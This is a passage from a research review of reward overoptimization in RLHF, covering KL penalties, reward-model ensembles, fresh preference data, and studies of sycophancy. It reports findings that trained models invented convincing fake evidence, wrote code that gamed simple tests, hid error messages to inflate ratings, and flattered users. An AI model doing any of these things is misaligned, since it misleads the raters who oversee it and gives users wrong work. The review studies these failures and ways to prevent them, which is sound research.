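For any given outcome, a capable agent that tries to bring it about has some chance of succeeding, averaged over the environments it might face. The attainability q is that average for the easiest outcome to attain. D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and the performance of an agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward. If acceptable performance is 0.5 and the arbitrary-reward agent's performance is 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If q is one in a million, a safe reward then needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used fewer than 65,000 to train their summarizer.

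The division by q is there because the developer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to identify enough of them that at least one probably is. Marklund and colleagues think realistic values of q are so small that the requirement is prohibitive. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas a reward model is meant to generalize. They extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that clustering wouldn't help much. How far the result applies to real reward models depends on how well they generalize to outcomes unlike any that people have judged, which the theorem can't establish.

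Their result about limited optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a harmless starting policy. Under mild conditions, however little information about people's preferences a developer can provide, some combination of reward and penalty strength produces a better policy than the starting one. This doesn't conflict with catastrophic Goodhart, because they assume a finite number of outcomes and policies, so rewards can't grow without limit. The result also doesn't specify how strong the penalty needs to be.

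### Penalties in practice

Published values of β are hard to compare because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and β by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, so the same β can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 1, while Yue and colleagues, training on mathematics, tried 0.001. Some developers avoid the scale problem by adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, but this is one of the cases in which Kwa and colleagues expect heavy-tailed errors to do the most harm.

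Several reinforcement learning recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO (2025), omit the KL penalty, as did most of Yue and colleagues' runs. Omitting it is easier to defend when a program checks the answers. With a reward of 0 or 1, no rare output can get an extreme score, and a policy that is learning to reason at length may have to move far from its base model. But a checker can still accept a wrong answer and reward it as much as a correct one. The case for omitting the penalty is also weaker when the reward depends on a model's judgment, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

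A very small penalty offers little more protection than none. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion and always earns the full reward of 1. A policy that used it every time would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, which lowers the objective by only 0.02 at a β of 0.001. Switching to the exploit would therefore raise the objective even for a policy that already earned 0.95 without it. The main protection in such a run is that training will probably never sample so rare an exploit.

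PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which makes the policy's divergence from the base model grow much more slowly. In the 2022 experiments, this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

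## What reward-model ensembles and fresh preference data correct

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the base model, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Developers have two main ways to reduce those errors. They can score each answer with an ensemble of reward models, so that a bad answer earns a high reward only if more than one of them overrates it. They can also ask raters for new comparisons during training, using answers from the current policy.

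### How an ensemble scores an answer

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons and differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. Training pushes the members toward similar scores on answers like the ones people compared. The data hardly constrain the scores of unfamiliar answers, so those scores depend more on the seed and tend to differ between members. Wide disagreement therefore suggests that an answer is unlike those the raters compared.

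Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores into one reward. Mean optimization averages them, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses

mean score − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets the cost of disagreement. The table applies each rule, with λ at 0.5, to invented scores for two answers.

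| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Strange | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

One reward model overrates the strange answer so badly that the mean favors it, while the other two rules favor the familiar one. Those two rules would also favor the familiar answer if the strange one were excellent and four of the five models had underrated it, so their caution can lead them to reject good answers.

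An ensemble's lowest score and variance are meaningful only if its members share a scale. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. The lowest score for that prompt would then nearly always come from the same member. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

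### What the first experiments found

Both studies date from 2023 and used models that are tiny by current standards. Coste and colleagues repeated OpenAI's overoptimization experiment with open models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Because people often disagree about such pairs, they also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random. They trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each and optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

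In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Neither cautious rule showed any overoptimization, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A β of 0.01 was enough, and it did not noticeably reduce quality. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a β of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

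With noisy labels and plain averaging, the variance among the ensemble's reward models grew about 2.5 times during training, as the policy moved toward answers on which they disagreed. An uncertainty penalty on this disagreement (λ = 0.1) limited the growth to about 20%.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether the members of an ensemble differ enough to correct each other's errors, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. Those 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds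 scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles helped more when their members were pretrained separately. In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the separately pretrained ensemble's choices above the base model's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

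Reinforcement learning still exploited errors in even the best ensembles. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but about 50% of the model's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The separate reward models had all favored the same habits, so combining them did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well where good and bad answers are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

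The two studies' results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of labels. Randomly flipped labels favor no particular kind of answer, whereas people's choices contain regularities, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every member of the ensemble can learn and exaggerate.

Pretraining several models from scratch is also expensive, so most developers would look for a cheaper method. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one network with three output layers, each giving its own score. It reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. But those three models all started from the same pretrained model, so the test doesn't show how much a more varied ensemble would have helped.

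### How much a shared error limits an ensemble

A simple calculation separates what an ensemble can remove from what it can't. Suppose each reward model's error has two independent parts. One part is common to all the members and has a standard deviation of 0.8. The other belongs to that member alone and has a standard deviation of 0.6. Averaging k members shrinks only the second part, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of

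√(0.8² + 0.6²/k)

For one model this is 1.0, the same error as in the earlier best-of-n example, where true quality also had a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the error for larger ensembles and the expected quality of the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers. The last column assumes each model has the same total error, but none of it is shared with the other models.

| Reward models | Error of the average | Quality of the winner | Quality if no error were shared |
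|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 2.48 | 2.96 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 2.52 | 3.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 2.53 | 3.24 |

Five members achieve most of the possible improvement, and no number of them brings the error below 0.8. This fits the experiments by Coste and colleagues, who saw little difference between four members and five. Disagreement among members reflects only the individual error of 0.6, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the total error, and an answer that exploits the error the members share would look safe.

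A developer could assume larger errors than the ensemble's disagreement suggests, but too much pessimism also does harm. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a policy trained to do well under the worst scores within a certain distance of the learned ones. Its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. A policy trained to minimize regret did better, at 1.43. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for whatever the true scores turn out to be.

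Suppose two answers have learned scores of 2 and 1, and the true scores may differ from these by 3 points in total. In the worst case for reward, the score of whichever answer the policy favors is lowered. The policy that maximizes worst-case reward therefore gives each answer half the time, ignoring that one scored higher. The policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives the first answer two thirds of the time, so it still hedges but uses the information in the scores.

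### Going back to the raters

Fresh comparisons can remove some errors that every member of an ensemble shares. The raters in the assistant task had shown no preference for lists, so if they had seen a policy that answered half of all questions with a list, their choices would have corrected the reward models. The Pong agent had the same problem because its reward model was trained only on early comparisons.

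Anthropic made repeated collection of preference data part of its method in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues reported that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data on good answers. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They trained a new reward model and a new policy on the combined data, then repeated the process. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic typically did this about once a week, as did Meta for Llama 2. Preference training makes a policy's answers more alike, so Bai and colleagues kept some variety in the data by showing raters answers from several versions of the policy at once.

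To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One policy's data came entirely from early models, and the other's was an even mixture from early models, best-of-n samples and policies trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

The new comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched raters' choices in 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but in only 67% of comparisons between the newest policies' answers. As answers improve, the differences between them get subtler, and the reward model probably learns less from each new label.

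The question raters are asked matters as much as when they are asked it. Some of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The company had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses to harmful requests, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what a thoughtful reply would look like. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

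### What repeated rounds achieve

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of how overoptimization changes from round to round. The researchers ran four rounds, each adding comparisons on 1,000 prompts, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the rater. The experiments were small, with a policy of 410 million parameters and mostly 70-million-parameter reward models, but the researchers repeated nearly all of them with eight random seeds.

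The researchers varied which comparisons the reward model learns from, how to combine the reward models from different rounds, and where the policy starts each round. The most reliable method was to train the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the base model. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, worked less well. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances for every method of combining the data.

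Restarting matters because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model doesn't easily unlearn it. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been updated. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement but did not match a full restart. The drawback of restarting is that each round discards what the previous policy learned.

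An ensemble of the reward models from successive rounds did no better than the latest one alone when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, it did nearly as well as pooling all the comparisons. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Four rounds are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear, but the results show that repeatedly collecting comparisons delays it considerably, which largely supports Christiano's argument for retraining.

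### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

The main practical obstacle is collecting enough judgments, particularly when only experts can give them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to learn more from each judgment by using the expert's written comments as well as the score. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model played the expert, and the reward came from a copy of the model being trained that had been taught to imitate the expert.

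The researchers measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores. Training against a fixed grader achieved 8% of that improvement on stories and 39% on research plans, even when they stopped training at the best point. Rewriting the grader's instructions after each round of feedback brought both figures to about 35%, so it helped only with stories. Fine-tuning the grader on fresh feedback worked much better, achieving about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments and all of it with 3 times fewer. On research plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer.

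The written comments made a large difference. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores became more accurate after every update, but the policy was overoptimizing against it again within 200 training steps. Conventional reward models also learn from choices without comments, so frequent updates alone may not prevent overoptimization for long. Ye and Benton also asked the expert about the answers on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, but this worked no better than choosing answers at random. That result is a little disappointing for anyone hoping to use disagreement to decide what raters should see, though the test covered only graders that learned from examples or rubrics in their prompts.

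Other methods update the reward model without asking people for new preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and adjusts a small part of the reward model at every training step. Compared with the same algorithm without this method, the win rate rose by 5.2% to 8.0% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on Reddit summaries. Each update treats the answer the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. This can help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy's style, but if it ranks a flattering answer first, the update will make it more confident in that ranking.

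A more adversarial approach is to look for the reward model's flaws before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a fixed reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, the auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers. The tests included sycophancy and code written to game its checks. A model trained to game the code checks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't rewarded for sycophancy. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others, which is encouraging because a developer can't list every exploit in advance.

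*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes adversarially training a reward model, then using it for RLHF on two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The policies drifted less from their starting points than policies trained against ordinary reward models. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers 57.7% of the time and the original's 37.3%. The judge's preference is more useful evidence than the reduced drift, which could mean only that the policy had less to learn from the adversarially trained reward model. Stronger adversarial training did not produce significantly better answers than medium-strength training.

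In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt only to each other may settle on the same shortcuts. They cite a study in which a model's self-generated rewards alone often failed to produce a reliable judge, and conclude that the process still needs external human preference data. Attacks can reveal that a reward model scores an answer strangely, but someone still has to know the right score.

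### The errors that remain

Ensembles and fresh comparisons both bring the learned reward closer to human approval, but neither can correct an error that the raters make consistently. Suppose that the shared error of 0.8 in the earlier calculation combines 0.64 from gaps in the comparisons and 0.48 from the raters' consistent mistakes. (The squares of the two add up to the square of 0.8.) If fresh comparisons filled every gap, five reward models would have an average error of 0.55 instead of 0.84. Even with unlimited models and comparisons, an error of 0.48 would remain.

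More data can hide such a mistake. If 77% of hurried raters prefer the function that ignores leap years, that figure can be estimated to within about 4 percentage points from 100 comparisons and about 0.4 from 10,000. With the larger sample, the reward models in an ensemble would agree more closely that the faulty function is better, so the penalty for disagreement would shrink.

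## Whether training makes models better at misleading human raters

Training could make the raters' consistent mistakes more frequent, because the policy produces the outputs they judge. The relevant measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judge to be correct.

Selection alone should somewhat raise the share of wrong answers that raters approve. In the earlier example of 100 answers, 21 were obviously wrong and 9 were convincingly wrong, so raters approved about 30% of the wrong answers. After training removed the obvious errors, raters approved 99% of the remaining wrong answers, although the model had learned nothing new about persuasion. How large this effect is with real people, and whether accuracy improves enough to make up for it, are empirical questions.

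### An experiment with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers so they could compare human approval with true quality. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options per question, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which average 34 per problem.

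The policies were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, trained first on example answers and then with PPO. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments on this kind of task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' responses.

The researchers did not have enough human evaluations to train a reward model for programs, so they simulated a hurried rater. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with real raters' verdicts, slightly below the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

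Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False approval rate |
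|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simulated rater | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase in false approvals. A few gullible raters can't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

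The best evidence that the reward caused the change, rather than reinforcement learning itself, comes from a control. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose far less than it had under the original reward. The arguments for wrong answers were often so unconvincing that readers said they were unsure, and the students judging programs became more confident and better calibrated.

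### How wrong answers got past the raters

Before training, the model often made obvious mistakes, such as arguing for option A and then switching to B, or inventing evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up a quotation with precise figures for the economic benefits to Australia, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and its errors about cause and effect became subtler.

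Training changed the wrong programs in a similar way. The trained model's wrong programs typically passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the initial model's usually failed the first. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students relied more on their tests. In one case, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its structure was clear enough that the error was easy to find. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the student wrote.

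Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that pass such tests. Surprisingly, this generalized well to tests written by other people, which the model had never seen.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal activations would reveal its errors. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, which researchers at Anthropic had built to detect a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The probe had scored 99.3% on that task, on a measure where guessing gets 50%. On the models in this experiment, probing did little better than guessing, even with a more flexible classifier and a search for the best settings. One possible reason is that the trigger switches a sleeper agent into a distinct mode, while a model trained on approval may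 have no internal signal that its argument is wrong. Whatever the reason, a detector's success on a purpose-built deceptive model is weak evidence that it will catch errors that ordinary training makes persuasive.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment's code and found that its question-answering setup was much less standard than it seemed. Other researchers often cited the experiment as a test of standard practice. But the reward model scored each answer and argument without access to the story that the question was about, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it.

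The policy saw little more, because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. The policies they trained with this code chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and then defended it. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the judge couldn't recognize it, training could teach the policy little except how to argue.

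Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again, accuracy barely exceeded chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

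Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because human raters often have limited information too. This is a fair description of their own raters, who had three minutes to read, when a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 at an ordinary pace. The argument is weaker as a defense of hiding the story from the policy, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not do that. The paper also didn't mention either restriction.

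The rerun overturns the claim that this kind of training does not make the model more accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, so the effect on the false approval rate is still unknown. Their model still got 28% of questions wrong, and people may find those wrong answers more convincing than the ones it gave before training. As in the example of 100 answers, a model can become both more accurate and harder to correct.

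In the programming task, the critics found that about 30% of problem descriptions exceeded the 384 tokens that the policy could see. The policy also had to fit its solution into 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics did not rerun this task. The simulated reward matters more than the truncation because it accepted any program that passed two easy tests. The result shows the effect of optimizing against careless checking, but the experiment did not use a reward model trained on human judgments.

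The remaining finding is narrower than the title suggests. With small models and hurried raters, training against an evaluator that couldn't check the work made wrong work more convincing. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is plausible, especially for future models, and say it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on users' reactions (OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for flattery in 2025). Whether it applies to a particular training run depends on how much of the work the evaluator can verify, which more time or better tools would increase.

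### When raters see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) study the general version of this problem, in which raters judge what they believe happened from incomplete observations. For example, an agent might install software while a rater sees only its log. A clean log makes the rater 90% confident that the installation worked, while an error message shows that it failed. If half the installations fail, an agent that reports every error gets an average score of 0.45. An agent that hides its error messages scores 0.9, though its installations fail just as often. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent makes its successes more visible using effort that the rater would have preferred it to spend on the task. They prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that is best by the raters'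 beliefs but not by the true reward must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best policy. Knowing exactly what raters can see sometimes lets a developer recover the true reward from their choices, but in other cases several rewards fit those choices equally well. The theorem assumes idealized raters and fully optimized policies, so it explains why training might lead models to mislead people but doesn't measure how often this happens.

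### Training for satisfaction and training for persuasion

Two further experiments changed what a model was optimized for and measured whether what it wrote was true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested a model on the Marketplace benchmark before and after RLHF. Afterward, more than 80% of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). This before-and-after comparison is evidence that the training caused the change, but only for the model and reward that the researchers used.

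In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) explicitly rewarded persuasion. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people and measured how far people's opinions moved. Post-training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. One training method was a form of best-of-n, in which a reward model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

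This experiment shows that a reward for persuading people can conflict with accuracy in real conversations, even when the reward model is only used to select replies. It doesn't show that preference training has the same effect, because ordinary chatbot developers don't ask raters which answer changed their mind. How much the result matters for RLHF depends on how closely raters' preferences resemble a measure of persuasion.

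### Why agreement can grow under optimization

The simplest way for a model to please a user with a wrong answer is to agree with the user's mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly when optimizing a reward makes this kind of agreement more common. Its β is the inverse of the penalty weight, but in the formulas below β is still the penalty weight.

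Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if response y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's base probability by w(y) and divides by the average of w. Writing E₀ for an average over the base model's responses and E* for an average over the best policy's responses gives

E*[g] = E₀[g · w] / E₀[w]

E*[g] − E₀[g] = (E₀[g · w] − E₀[g] · E₀[w]) / E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w) / E₀[w]

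The left side of the second line is the change in how often the model endorses the false belief. The denominator on the right is always positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward covary positively across the base model's responses. The same formula holds for any other behavior. For best-of-n, the change is n · Cov₀(g, uⁿ⁻¹), where u is the fraction of the base model's responses that a given response outscores.

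When optimization is weak, w is close to 1 + r/β, so sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. Under stronger optimization, the highest rewards dominate the average of w, and the direction can reverse. Suppose half of a base model's responses correct the user, and all of these get a reward of 1. The other half agree. Of those, nine tenths are clumsy and get 0, while one tenth are charming and get 4. The average reward is then 0.4 for agreeing, compared with 1 for correcting.

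| β | Average weight, agreement | Average weight, correction | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 50% |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 48% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 1 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 299 | 7.39 | 98% |

A developer who measured average rewards or tested the policy after a little training would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. The reversal can also go the other way if a few corrections score extremely well.

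The base model's habits matter too. If p is the share of its responses that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreement and correction, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / E₀[w]

Shapira and colleagues point out that when the base model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks, p(1 − p) is close to zero, which removes almost all of the effect. This protects against weak optimization but not strong optimization. In the business plan example, the flattering answer had a base probability of 0.1%, so p(1 − p) was about 0.001. At β = 0.5, the answer's weight was still large enough to raise its probability to 51%.

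To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, they used factual questions to which the user adds a wrong guess or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar at all three model sizes.

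These averages predicted the effect of optimization. In best-of-n sampling from a separate model, sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it. The best-of-n result isolates the effect of the reward, but the PPO comparison uses only one pair of models.

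The researchers obtained the two sets of responses by instructing the model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first, and the first instruction probably also made its tone warmer. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for warmth. The reward models are also much smaller than those that leading developers use. On most of the prompts, the average reward favored correction, a result that defenders of RLHF could fairly cite.

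The theory also yields a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty of β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every response that endorses the false belief. This returns agreement to exactly its base rate with the smallest possible change to the trained policy. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.85 at β = 1 and 1.85 at β = 0.5. Shapira and colleagues have not tested it in training, though they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method also needs an automatic detector of agreement, and they warn that a model optimized against the detector may exploit its errors. The model might learn to endorse a mistake by framing the issue selectively, without ever saying that the user is right.

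### Do raters reward agreement?

If optimization can only amplify a preference that the reward already contains, we need to know how raters' choices put that preference there. When a reward model fits those choices perfectly, the difference in average reward between agreement and correction equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can favor correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.1, so its average reward is slightly lower.

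In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to find this preference in real data. They labeled pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset with 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Other things being equal, people favored responses that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They also favored truthful responses. The analysis covers only which responses people preferred, which is one step in the argument that RLHF causes sycophancy, though many later papers cite it as evidence for that conclusion.

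Newer evidence suggests that the preference is weaker and less uniform than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model grade tens of thousands of comparisons for how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of Anthropic's comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable.

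Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. For those invalid claims, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred to see the user challenged. A general liking for agreement therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that rewarding agreement with valid claims may still teach a model to agree more in general. To avoid this, the reward model would have to learn to tell valid claims from invalid ones, which is harder than learning that raters tend to prefer agreement.

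Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models trained on their votes more sycophantic, because a person who writes a mistaken prompt is likely to still believe the mistake when judging the answer. The 23.4-point gap is consistent with this conjecture, but it is weak evidence because the datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, feedback from users is riskier than feedback from independent raters.

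In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would reward sycophancy, but the study doesn't show how the 11 models became sycophantic.

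Automated judges can create the same pressure as human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against written rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played down the same values. Only the rubrics differed, so the reward must have caused the difference. But the effect was modest even though the researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to mislead a judge, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

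### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

A chatbot's sycophancy could also come from earlier stages of training. To separate the effects of the stages, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. Three separate tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows the sycophancy scores before and after preference training.

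| Test | SmolLM3 (3B) | OLMo 3 (7B) | Tülu 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
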